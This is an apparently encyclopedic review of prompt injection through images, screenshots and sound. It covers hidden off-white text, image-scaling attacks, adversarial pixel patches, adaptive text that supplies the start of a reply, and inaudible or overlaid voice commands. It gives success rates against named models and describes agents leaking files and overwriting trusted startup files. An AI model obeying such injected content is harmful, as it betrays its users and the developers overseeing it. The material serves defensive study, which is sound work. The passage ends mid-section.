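# Prompt injection through images, sound and other sensor data, and designs that keep perception from giving orders

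## What is prompt injection, and how can a picture or a sound carry an instruction?

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places instructions in material that an AI system processes, so that the system serves the attacker instead of its user. The material can be an email or a web page or, if the system accepts images and sound, a photograph, screenshot or recording. In an early case from October 2023, a user gave GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, a picture containing text and asked for a description. The text contained a different request, which GPT-4V carried out instead of describing the picture. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) collected this example and several others in *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V*.

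In one of the other examples, a harmless one, Willison uploaded a photograph of a giant pumpkin on a set of scales and asked how big the pumpkin was. The model picked out the number 2,749 on the display and inferred that the pumpkin probably weighed 2,749 pounds. People want models to be able to use text in images this way, and the attack depends on the same ability. The stranger's order in the other picture reached the model in the same form as this evidence about the pumpkin, as text in an image.

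In an indirect prompt injection, a third party puts the instruction in content that the system processes while working. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction to approve the CV in its text, and the model follows it. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction into their own message, and the victim is the developer whose rules the message overrides. Pictures and sounds matter mostly as carriers of indirect injections, because people often show assistants images that somebody else made.

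### One sequence for instructions and data

A language model works on a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts what comes next. The developer's rules, the user's request, the web page the system has fetched and the model's own earlier replies are all part of that sequence. Developers put markers around each part to show its role, such as "user" or "tool output", and train models to give some roles more authority than others. But the markers are also just tokens, and no separate mechanism checks that a command came from someone entitled to give it.

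*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that role markers had little effect on how a model internally represented the role of a passage. The researchers wrapped each of several passages of ordinary web text in five different role markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal activity. Since the wording was identical, the classifier could learn only the trace that a marker leaves. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening. It gave passages of the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning under the correct markers, 83% with the markers removed, and 85% with the whole conversation inside user markers. The probabilities barely changed because they depended almost entirely on the style of the text.

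The confusion that matters for prompt injection is between user and tool text. Text written in the style of a user's message but marked as a tool's output still registered as the user's at 88% in one model and 79% in another. This measure also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that acts through tools, over several steps) leak private data, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the least confusion to 70% in the group with the most. In a related experiment, Ye and colleagues reworded forged passages to keep the argument but remove the style, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%, which suggests that the link is more than a correlation. These experiments used only text, so they don't show how strongly a model's internal state registers that words came from a picture.

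### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection after an older attack on databases, as a passage quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* explains. Suppose a website looks up customers by pasting whatever name a visitor types into a query written in SQL, the language of database queries. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change what the query does, and perhaps read or delete the whole table.

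Parameterised queries solve this problem structurally. The programmer sends the database a query with a placeholder for the visitor's text. The database engine fixes the structure of the query and treats the text only as a value. If the text is SQL, the engine searches for a customer with that name and finds none. Nobody has to recognise the attack or guess its wording. The method works only where programmers use it, and SQL injection still occurs.

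David C objects to the comparison because it makes people expect a similar fix for language models. A database engine carries out instructions but only stores or compares data. A language model has no such distinction and only predicts the next token, so a developer has no way to pass in a web page purely as data. Role markers don't provide one, because, as the gardening conversation showed, a model can still treat the text between them as something other than what they label it. David C describes the usual remedies (training models to prefer the real instructions, labelling the data, detecting attacks) as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks it, and thinks that prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

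The post borrows the term "confused deputy" from computer security, where it means a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so developers should limit what it can do and accept that some risk will remain. This argument is about how current models work. It doesn't rule out building a model with a truly separate channel for data, or separating data from instructions outside the model, as designs that split planning from perception do.

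### Two routes from the senses to the model

Pictures and sounds can enter the sequence by transcription or by encoding, and some systems use both.

In transcription, a separate program turns the input into text before the language model receives anything. Speech recognition does this for a voice assistant, and optical character recognition does it for a scanned document. The resulting words join the sequence like any others, so everything above applies to them. The transcript can include anything the recogniser picks up, regardless of who said or wrote it, such as speech from a television in the background or a caption in the corner. Transcription removes much of the context that would help a person judge the words. If the recogniser catches writing so faint that a reader would miss it, that writing looks the same in the transcript as the rest of the text. However, a pattern of pixels that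 doesn't alter the transcript has no effect, and a developer can search the transcript for suspicious text.

Encoding skips the transcript. An image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and computes vectors (lists of numbers) that represent what is in them, and an audio encoder does something similar with a recording. Further processing brings these vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, write the arrangement as a formula, which in simplified notation is:

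output = D( E(text) ‖ V(image) )

E turns the words of the prompt into vectors, V is the image encoder, the double bar joins the two lists end to end, and D is the language model that continues the sequence. The study tested two models. In LLaVA, which is open, a single matrix converts V's output into input for D. PandaGPT uses an encoder that compresses an entire input into one vector, the same size as the vector the language model uses for a single token.

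The formula helps explain how a picture can carry an instruction. D receives both the picture and the user's words as vectors and processes them through the same layers, so either can influence the output. The picture may contain legible writing, which a good encoder captures along with the shapes and colours. It may also contain changes to the pixels that look like noise to a person but steer the output towards what the attacker wants.

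In the second case, the image need not contain a hidden sentence. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried to make images whose vectors matched those of a written command, but failed because the image encoder and the text encoder place their outputs in different regions of the space. The pictures that worked affected the output without being a translation of any text, so a filter that inspects text may have nothing to inspect. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) notes that two defences in current use, classifiers that look for instructions and filters that look for improbable wording, examine the text input but not the pixels of an accompanying image.

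### Where the idea came from

Written words in pictures could mislead AI models before chatbots accepted images. In early 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Two months later, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported that single units inside CLIP respond both to a thing and to its written name. The researchers exploited this by taping a piece of paper with the word "iPod" to an apple, which CLIP then classified as an iPod. OpenAI called this a typographic attack and noted that it requires only pen and paper.

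*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* tested how often the trick works by overlaying words on 1,000 photographs from a standard test set and counting a success when the corresponding category became CLIP's top answer. The success rate depended heavily on the word, from 36% for one to 97% for the best, with about 7% of the pixels changed. The results show that writing can outweigh the rest of the picture, though none of these words were instructions. Irrelevant text still biases CLIP encoders, which serve as the visual front end of many modern vision-language models (models that take images and text together), according to *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026). *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark of 99 such models in which typographic attacks cut accuracy by 26% on average.

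In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the term indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They attacked Microsoft's Bing Chat and several test applications built on GPT-4. In one demonstration, text on a web page that was invisible to the human reader affected the assistant in the browser's sidebar. They argued that an application that fetches outside material blurs the line between data and instructions, so processing a stranger's page comes close to running a stranger's program. The paper's last figure shows a picture with writing on it that made LLaVA misidentify the contents. Greshake and colleagues believed this was the first visual prompt injection because it targeted the language model rather than the visual one.

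In July, Bagdasaryan and colleagues altered pictures and recordings so that LLaVA or PandaGPT would output text of the attacker's choice, such as a message luring the user to a malicious site. In a second version, the model's first reply contained an instruction, which kept influencing later answers because chatbots reprocess the conversation at every turn. The model could still discuss the picture's actual contents correctly. Users themselves upload images they found online or received by email, so the attack could reach even a chatbot with no internet connection.

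The paper presents these attacks as proofs of concept, and they have considerable limits. They required full access to the model's internals, and the paper set no bound on how visible the changes could be. In the version with the lasting instruction, the user could see the instruction in the model's first reply. Writing the command on the picture or speaking it in the recording did not work on either model. This seems inconsistent with Greshake and colleagues' paper, where the picture did affect LLaVA. Perhaps the results differ because making a model misname an object, which is close to a typographic attack, is easier than making it obey a sentence.

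GPT-4V could read text far better, which removed that obstacle within months. In October 2023 Riley Goodside, a specialist in prompting, uploaded what looked like a blank white square and asked what it said. GPT-4V replied that it did not know, then advertised a sale at Sephora, a chain of cosmetics shops. The square contained an instruction in off-white text on a white background. According to Willison, the trick required only a choice of colour. An attacker no longer needed to know anything about machine learning to hide an instruction from the user while keeping it readable to the model.

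### Jailbreaks, adversarial examples and false readings

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, as Willison (2024) complains. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model to make it break its own safety rules, whereas in an indirect injection the user is the victim. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) observes that a jailbreaker states the harmful goal openly, so a picture that aids the jailbreak has no competing task to defeat. An injected picture has to override the user's honest request, which makes the attack harder. We can therefore learn little about injection from the success rates of visual jailbreaks.

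An adversarial example is an input with a small change that makes a system misperceive it. If a classifier f gives the correct label y for an image x, the attacker looks for a change δ such that f(x + δ) is some other label. The images and recordings of Bagdasaryan and colleagues rely on the same kind of mathematics, which is one reason people confuse prompt injection with adversarial examples. But an ordinary adversarial example produces a wrong label, whereas theirs added a command and left the model's perception of the scene mostly intact. Typographic attacks on CLIP use words, but they are closer to adversarial examples because they also produce a wrong label.

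Sensor spoofing means feeding a sensor a false signal. For example, an attacker can make a car's LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, report an obstacle that isn't there. The car may brake in response, but the signal contains no instruction. A system that could never follow instructions in its sensor data would therefore be immune to injection, but it could still crash because of a false reading.

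### How researchers measure attacks

Prompt injection is usually measured by the attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or scenarios in which the attacker reaches the goal. Both measures are correct, but they can give very different figures for the same attack. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attacker can make 20 independent attempts in each scenario, the chance of at least one success per scenario is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

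It matters just as much whether the attack is adaptive, meaning that the attacker designed or refined it with knowledge of the defence. Testing a model on a fixed list of old attacks only shows how well it copes with those attacks. Ye and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and others in which human attackers routinely reached a 100% success rate against models with near-perfect scores on safety benchmarks.

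Researchers also distinguish attacks by access. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internals, including the numerical weights that training produced, and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the replies, as is normal with a commercial model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues justified assuming white-box access by noting that developers release strong models openly. Chen and colleagues tested attacks that prepare an image on an open model and use it on a closed one, and none succeeded. They suggest this is because a language model has so many possible outputs. A classifier with K categories has only K, but a model that writes L tokens from a vocabulary of N has N to the power L. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a reply of 20 tokens, there are 10 to the power 100 possible replies, and the attacker needs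 exactly one of them.

Chen and colleagues tested their own black-box, adaptive attack under strict conditions. The user makes a specific, legitimate request about an image, the attacker controls only the image, and the attack must cause real harm, such as an unauthorised tool call, to count as a success. Traditional attacks, which write instructions on the image, succeeded in at most 18% of test cases against commercial models. The adaptive attack, which could try repeatedly, reached at least 47% against commercial models including GPT-5.5 when the goal was a tool call, and at least 82% against models with openly available weights. The commercial models read text in images very well, yet often did not let it displace the user's request. Chen and colleagues think that models may get less training in following instructions through images than through text, and so tend to treat writing in a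 picture as data. If so, this protection is a by-product of how developers happen to train their models. The adaptive attack's higher success rates show that an attacker who keeps trying can often get past it.

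## How have images and screenshots taken over AI assistants and agents?

The simplest way to attack an assistant through an image is to write instructions on the image. Anyone looking at the screen could read them, but people hand tasks to agents so that they don't have to look. An agent that shops or answers email reads many pages of text written by strangers, and any of it could contain an instruction.

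### Writing in plain sight

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents on imitations of five services: Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging app and an email client. In each of the 306 test cases, the user wants something harmless, such as the cheapest pair of glasses. A pop-up advertisement, chat message or email contains the attacker's instruction, such as to upload a private file or delete data. Three language models read the record of each run and voted on whether the agent had attempted the attacker's task and whether it had completed it. These verdicts matched human labels 98% of the time for attempts and 95% for completions.

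Six of the agents worked only inside a browser. On the shopping, travel and news sites, they attempted the attacker's task in at least 94% of cases and usually completed it. GPT-5, for example, completed it in 84% to 97% of cases. The other two were computer-use agents, which work from screenshots and act by clicking and typing. They had full access to the machine. The one running on Claude Sonnet 3.5 completed 4% of the attacks on Amazon and none on the BBC site, but 51% in the messaging app.

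These figures reflect more than vision, because the injected text was also in each page's code, where a browser agent could read it. That makes it harder to compare browser agents with computer-use agents. On Amazon, Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed every attack as a browser agent and 32% as a computer-use agent. Cao and colleagues credit the extra protections in Anthropic's computer-use system for the lower rate. That may be part of the explanation, but the two types of agent also faced different test cases, and in the messaging app the browser agent completed fewer attacks (17%) than the computer-use agent (46%).

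Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 97% of email cases when the user had asked it to reply to messages, but in 17% when the user had asked for a summary. Replying already involves sending something, so an attacker's instruction to send something fits the task. An attacker who doesn't know the user's request can still guess what people usually do in a given app.

Phone agents have the same weakness. In *MIRAGE*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted text into the reviews, comments and profiles in screenshots from ten popular apps, matching each app's style. Across the 1,111 altered screenshots, five models chose the attacker's action between 23% and 30% of the time. The attack's success rate varied more by app than by model, averaging from 20% on TikTok to 43% on Amazon. Some of these failures may be ordinary mistakes, because the researchers wrote the users' goals so that at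 least one piece of user content was still plausible to tap. They also found practically no correlation (−0.03) between how realistic an altered screenshot looked and whether the attack worked, so filtering out odd-looking comments would probably not help much.

An injection can also do harm by changing a model's answer. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer, one per patient and three for each of six imaging techniques, including CT, ultrasound and endoscopy. They asked four models to describe the images, and in 594 attacks they added an instruction to call the organ healthy. The table shows the share of queries in which the model missed the tumour.

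| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Some of these attacks put the instruction in the text prompt, where it was about as harmful as in the image, and others put it in a preceding image, where it did less harm. Someone attacking a hospital needs more access than someone who posts a review. Clusmann and colleagues suggest an attacker could get in through an outside imaging provider or a malicious browser extension.

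Some of the same researchers have since tested attacks on video. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 100 clips of operations, with tasks such as spotting a forgotten gauze sponge. When misleading text stayed on screen for the whole clip, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 80% to 50%, and that of the other three models fell from 65–74% to 16–24%. Text in a single frame did less harm, but it still lowered Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy by 31 percentage points when it appeared early in the clip.

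Zhang and colleagues also examined bleeding more closely, using injected text that made a false statement about whether there was any. This is more like the "iPod" label on the apple than an order, and a model that never followed instructions written in a video could still be misled by it. The researchers then asked the models to assess the colour, flow, source and quantity of the blood before giving a verdict, and these assessments went wrong too. They take this as evidence that the text disrupted perception and not only the final answer. But a model's written reasoning can also justify a conclusion already determined by the caption, and the experiment doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

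### Writing that people overlook

Goodside's trick of writing in off-white on white kept working after GPT-4V. In October 2025 the security team at Brave, a browser company, described instructions in screenshots that people could not see but that worked on AI browsers, including Perplexity's Comet. Willison, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, quotes the team's warning that if a user has signed in to a bank or an email account, asking the browser to summarize a Reddit post could be enough to let an attacker steal money or private data.

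Coding assistants also process images they find online. Davison (2026), in *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails*, describes a test by the security company DeepKeep in which a developer asked a model to add a basic information page to a website. Hidden instructions in an image from a public code repository led the model to also add a login system with administrator credentials that gave the attacker full access. DeepKeep also found that skewed lettering could get past scanners based on optical character recognition while the model still read it correctly. Davison gives no success rates, and DeepKeep sells security products, so the test is evidence that the attack can work but gives little indication of how often it does.

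In the cancer study, faint or tiny text worked about as well as large, clear text against GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint text worked less well against two Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 58% of tumours with large, clear text and 33% with faint text. For Claude 3 Opus, the share fell from 69% to 14%, which is lower than the 35% it missed with no attack and a sign of how noisy results from 18 images can be.

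Chen and colleagues measured the same thing on newer models with their adaptive attack. When the text almost matched its background, the attack's success rate fell from 47% to zero against Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but only from 85% to 77% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Very small text had a similar effect. It's unclear whether the first two models couldn't read the text or read it and didn't act on it. Either way, checking an image before uploading it gives a person much less protection with some models than with others.

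### Writing that appears when the system shrinks the image

Sometimes even a careful look at an image won't reveal an attack, because the model receives a different version. Many services shrink large uploads to save computing power. Each pixel in the small version combines the values of several neighbouring pixels in the original, and many different groups of pixels can produce the same value. An attacker can therefore choose the original pixels so that the picture looks harmless at full size but shows legible text once shrunk.

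SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* notes that scaling attacks on AI are not new. Their use against current assistants was new when the security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated it in August 2025. The firm's *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes how its researchers extracted user data through Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The attack also worked on Google Assistant, Gemini's web interface and Genspark, a product from another company. Black Hat Europe's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), the summary of a talk on this work, says the hidden prompts could make these systems run tools without authorisation.

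Once the image has shrunk, this is an ordinary written injection. Scaling hides the text from the user, but the attack still depends on the model following it. It is also the easiest of these attacks to prevent. CyberInsider's *Invisible image hack tricks AI tools into leaking sensitive user data* lists the firm's advice, which includes limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and showing users the picture that the model will actually receive. A preview doesn't help when an agent collects images by itself, because nobody looks at it. The firm also recommends asking the user to confirm sensitive actions, which would help regardless of how the attacker hid the text.

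### Pixel changes that contain no writing

In 2023 Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a model's weights to compute changes to an image's pixels that steered the model's output. They attacked only chatbots and set no limit on how visible the changes were. In later studies, researchers have made the changes harder to see and attacked agents.

In *MIRAGE*, which is unrelated to the phone study of the same name, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) considered a malicious advertiser on an honest website. The attacker controls only one region of the page, about the size of an advertisement. The researchers tested 163 tasks on saved screenshots of real websites, using agents that ran on small open models. One of these agents, SeeAct, first describes its next action in words and then matches the description to a button or link. It described the attacker's action in 95% to 98% of tasks, depending on the model,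 and the attack succeeded at both stages in 70% to 97%. Written instructions in the same region succeeded at the first stage in only 16% to 36% of tasks.

The altered images were also less conspicuous than a pop-up or a written command. Thirty people compared pairs of screenshots, one with these changes and one with a rival attack, and said which looked malicious. They picked the screenshot from Dai and colleagues in 22 of 300 comparisons. The study didn't test whether people would notice an altered screenshot shown by itself.

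In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed attacks through to their effects on a computer, rather than stopping once the model named the attacker's action. They put a patch of altered pixels on a web page that an agent visited during a harmless task. The attacker wanted the agent to open a terminal and run a command, for example to copy a private key or stop a service. Combining 15 such goals with two web pages, four user tasks and five models gave 600 cases.

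The researchers measured success at three points. They checked whether the model's output contained the attacker's command, and whether the agent's parser, the program that converts model output into clicks and keystrokes, recognised the command as an action. They then checked whether the files or services on the machine had changed.

| Model | Command in the output | Parser accepts it | Computer changes |
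|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

Most of the failures came from agents' mistakes, such as writing malformed commands, clicking in the wrong place, typing into the wrong window or repeatedly inspecting the page without acting. UI-TARS produced the attacker's command every time but never managed to carry it out. Cao and colleagues had also found, in their own test cases, that the attack influenced UI-TARS but the agent wasn't capable enough to finish the malicious task. These mistakes offer poor protection, because developers are working hard to remove them.

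When the attack did succeed, the user might have had no reason to suspect anything. In one run, the agent opened a terminal, copied the target file to the attacker's folder and then went back to installing the program the user had asked for.

The patches were fragile, though. Liu and colleagues computed each one on the same model they then attacked, and for a fixed place on the page. In one check, a patch produced the attacker's command in 11 of 12 attempts at its intended position and in none of 96 attempts at eight positions around it. A different window size or a banner at the top of the page might therefore break the attack. The user tasks also helped the attacker somewhat, since all four already required a terminal.

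An attacker who doesn't have the target's weights can compute the image changes on open models and hope that they carry over, which researchers call transfer. Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection*, tried this with CrossInject, an attack on two agents that write recipes and poems. Its success rate was 84% to 97% when the injected task was to classify the sentiment of a text and the instruction came in a local document. But besides changing the picture, CrossInject puts a written instruction in a document or web page and adds text to the user's own message, which an outsider normally can't do.

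Two results in the study show how much the altered image contributed. Without it, the average success rate on that task fell from 90% to 72%, so the image strengthened an attack that already worked most of the time. An earlier method that relied on the image alone scored 0% in every condition. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has difficulty extracting a malicious instruction even when an image encodes it.

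CrossMPI, an attack from May 2026, again needs no extra text. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) describes pixel changes that alter how the model interprets both the picture and the user's unchanged request. The changes target the model's middle layers, where image and text information combine, instead of the vectors that enter the model. The paper reports that the changes are hard to see and transfer between models. It leaves to future work images that succeed regardless of the user's prompt, so for now the attacker apparently needs a good idea of what the user will ask.

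### A stricter comparison of pixels and text

Chen and colleagues compared written text with transferred pixel changes under the same conditions. They took 100 document images from a public dataset, each with a question about its contents. The developer's instructions described a tool and allowed the model to use it only if the user's request explicitly required it. The attacker controlled only the image and tried to make the model call this tool with particular arguments. An attack succeeded only if the model issued a real tool call with the exact name and arguments. Announcing the call or writing program code for it counted as a failure.

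In a second test, the developer's instructions included the private details of an invented person, such as a health condition, and told the model not to reveal them. The attacker succeeded if the reply contained the chosen detail.

The pixel changes rarely worked. The researchers tried three methods, all of which computed the changes on other models, and success ranged from 0% to 10% on tool calls and never exceeded 1% on private details. To rule out other explanations, they had built one of the methods themselves, with more recent open models, higher-resolution images and no limit on how visible the changes could be. It scored 0% against all six targets. The obstacle seems to be transfer between models, at least when the attacker needs one exact string of text.

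Plain written instructions in the style of *VPI-Bench* worked somewhat better, averaging 8.7% for tool calls. Chen and colleagues then replaced the instructions with text that supplies the start of the reply the attacker wants, without describing a task or arguing for it. The model can do this and still answer the user's question, so the two requests conflict less. This change alone raised the average to 31.7%. In the full adaptive attack, another language model kept rewriting the text in response to the target's replies, with up to 1,600 tries per document.

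| Model | Tool call: plain instruction | Tool call: supplied reply, one try | Tool call: adaptive text | Private detail: adaptive text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 4% | 47% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 6% | 47% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 32% | 85% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24% | 78% | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0% | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 1% | 29% | 85% | 82% |

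The adaptive figures count the documents on which the search eventually succeeded. With one try, the success rates against the two most resistant models were 4% and 6%. But an attacker can do the searching in advance, on their own account, and publish only the image that worked. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, for which these percentages may not hold.

Attacks prepared in advance work less well when the attacker has to guess the model or the document. Images prepared against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 20% of documents with GPT-5.5 and 39% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the researchers kept the same model but moved the text to another document with a different question, the rates were 30% and 56%. Written text therefore transfers imperfectly, while pixel changes hardly transferred at all. A plausible reason is that these models have all learned to read the same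 language, whereas a computed pattern exploits details of a particular network.

The researchers also attacked a simulation of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, in a public channel on the chat service Discord. The attacker was an untrusted member of the channel, and OpenClaw's built-in prompts included a rule against following instructions from outside. Adaptive text messages without an image never succeeded against GPT-5.5 and had a 32% success rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro. A simpler message combined with an adapted image had a success rate of 90% against GPT-5.5 and 100% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. As in CrossInject, combining an image with text worked better than text alone, but here the image contained writing.

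The test's goal was to overwrite one of the files that OpenClaw loads into its trusted instructions every time it starts. A successful attacker could add a line that approves a forbidden action, then come back later to take advantage of that approval. The researchers then tried one image and one message on a real OpenClaw installation, which downloaded and ran a malicious script.

An important limitation of these tests is that the image always arrived as part of the user's turn, as if the user had uploaded it. An agent that fetches a page or takes a screenshot may receive the image as tool output, which developers train models to give less authority. Chen and colleagues expect the attack to be weaker in that case but didn't test it. Of the several simple defences they tried, the most consistent used a separate model to extract the text from the image, then gave that text to the main model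 between warnings not to follow it. The attack's success rate fell to 21% for GPT-5.5, 6% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attacker had not adapted the images to this defence.

### Why the published success rates disagree

Pixel changes succeeded more than 95% of the time for Dai and colleagues and almost never for Chen and colleagues, mainly because the attackers had different access. In the first study the attacker had the weights of the target model, while in the second the attacker had to prepare the image on other models. Dai and colleagues also attacked small open models, whereas Chen and colleagues' targets included the strongest commercial models of the time. Finally, Dai and colleagues counted a description close enough in meaning to the attacker's action as a success, which is much easier to achieve than an exact tool call.

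The two studies also reached opposite results on written instructions, which worked less well than pixel changes for Dai and colleagues and better for Chen and colleagues. These results are compatible, because each study gave its own method a long search and compared it with a less favourable version of the other. Dai and colleagues optimised each image for about an hour, while their written instructions used fixed wording. Chen and colleagues rewrote their text up to 1,600 times, while their pixel changes had to transfer from other models. Neither study shows which method would work better if both were given a long search and access to the model's weights.

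A second cause is the user's request, or the lack of one. Chen and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that many papers tested images with no user task, a generic one, or one that the attacker had chosen. In those tests, the injected instruction didn't have to override a competing request. Even a real request may be compatible with the attacker's goal. Calling an organ healthy is a possible answer to a request to describe the image, so the attacks in the cancer study were easier than those in a test where the model had to answer a question about a document and also call an unrelated tool.

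How a paper defines success can matter just as much. Across the same 600 cases, *AgentHijack* found a success rate of 84.5% when judged by the model's output, but 20.3% when judged by what happened on the computer. A paper that checked only the output would have accurately reported a rate about four times as high.

The dispute over *VPI-Bench* is harder to settle. Chen and colleagues say its attacks don't work reliably on newer models, citing rates of 0% to 18% for tool calls on the three commercial models. But they imitated the style of its written instructions on document images and didn't rerun the original websites and agents. The original agents had real tasks across several pages, some could read the injected text in the page code, and the models were older. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap in results. Only a rerun of the 306 cases with newer models would show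 how much of it comes from better models.

When the maker of a commercial model keeps its weights secret, written text is the more serious known threat to its users. Anyone can download an open model, so an attacker can prepare a patch on an exact copy of the victim's system and test it before publishing. People who choose an agent built on an open model therefore have to worry about both attacks, and a filter that searches images for text would miss the patch.

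## How have speech and other sounds been used to hijack AI systems?

Hijacking by sound is older than language models. The voice assistants of the 2010s, such as Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri, activated at a fixed phrase and carried out the command that followed, usually without checking whose voice it was, so a loudspeaker worked as well as a person. In June 2014 an actor in a television commercial spoke a command to an Xbox, and consoles in viewers' homes responded. In January 2017 a news presenter quoted a child who had ordered a dollhouse through Alexa, and the broadcast triggered further orders from viewers' devices.

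Anyone in the room could hear these commands. Later that year, *DolphinAttack* (2017) showed that an attacker could make them inaudible by shifting recorded speech above 20 kHz, the upper limit of human hearing. A microphone slightly distorts the sounds it picks up, and this distortion recreates the original speech as an electrical signal inside the device, which the speech recogniser processes as an ordinary command. The attack worked on Siri, Google Now, Alexa, Cortana and the assistants of Samsung and Huawei, according to *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023).

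The ultrasonic attack had a maximum range of about 175 cm, according to *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023). A similar attack in *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reached an Android phone from more than three metres away and an Amazon Echo from more than two. A later detector called EarArray recognised inaudible commands with 99% accuracy by using the fact that ultrasound fades faster than audible sound.

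These assistants treated everything after the wake phrase as an instruction, so they weren't confusing data with instructions. They were vulnerable because they didn't identify who was speaking.

### What changed when models began to listen

Newer audio models take in sound directly through an encoder and can treat it as data as well as instructions. A recorded meeting that a user wants summarized is data, while a request the user speaks aloud is an instruction. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* that one audio input can contain both.

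Older voice systems had separate modules for recognising speech, managing the dialogue and contacting outside services, so engineers could find where a decision came from. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how newer designs merge these functions. Some listen while they talk, or start preparing an action before the user has finished the sentence. The paper uses the term "commitment boundary" for the point at which a provisional interpretation becomes a stored memory, a plan or a request that the system can execute. A stray sentence from a television does little harm while the system can still discard it, but once it has become an entry in memory or a call to a payment service, the user may have to notice the mistake and undo it.

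### Plain speech from someone else

The simplest attack is to get the attacker's words into the recording. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2025) tested five models by inserting synthetic speech into audio files. In one experiment, the user typed a question about a recording, and the inserted voice asked a different one. The attack succeeded in 97% of attempts against GPT-4o-audio and 90% against Qwen2-Audio, but only 8% against Qwen-omni-turbo and 6% against Phi-4. Warning the models to stick to the user's question cut the rate to 68% for Qwen2-Audio but barely changed it for GPT-4o-audio.

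The test favored the attacker because the injected questions were harmless and close in subject to the user's, and each was the only question in its recording. Answering a spoken question is reasonable behavior for a model built for conversation. Hou and colleagues also found that models better at following instructions tended to resist the injected questions less, though five models are too few to establish a trend.

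Some of their attacks contained no words. In one example, the sound of a flushing toilet led a model to place an office conversation in a bathroom. Such attacks succeeded between 36% and 90% of the time, depending on the model. Like the typographic attacks on CLIP, they cause false readings.

All of these attacks used audio files. The dollhouse broadcast shows that plain speech played aloud could trigger older assistants. The best evidence on attacks played aloud to current agents comes from a study in which the attacker had to compete with the user's voice.

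### Speech hidden under the user's voice

*Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a third party plays a command nearby while a user is talking to an agent, for example on a phone. The attacker can't access the model's weights or its developer's instructions, control what the user says or time the overlap exactly. The researchers made the command louder and compressed it so that the model could detect it under the user's voice. They also opened it with a phrase resembling a system notice, to make the model treat it as a new instruction instead of background talk.

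The researchers prepared 200 pairs of user requests and malicious commands, covering eight kinds of situation, including smart homes and finance. They disguised the commands in ten ways. Two methods put the speech at or beyond the edge of human hearing. Five distorted it until it resembled noise or was hard to make out. The other three left it audible but hard to follow, by speeding it up or using a dialect or a foreign language.

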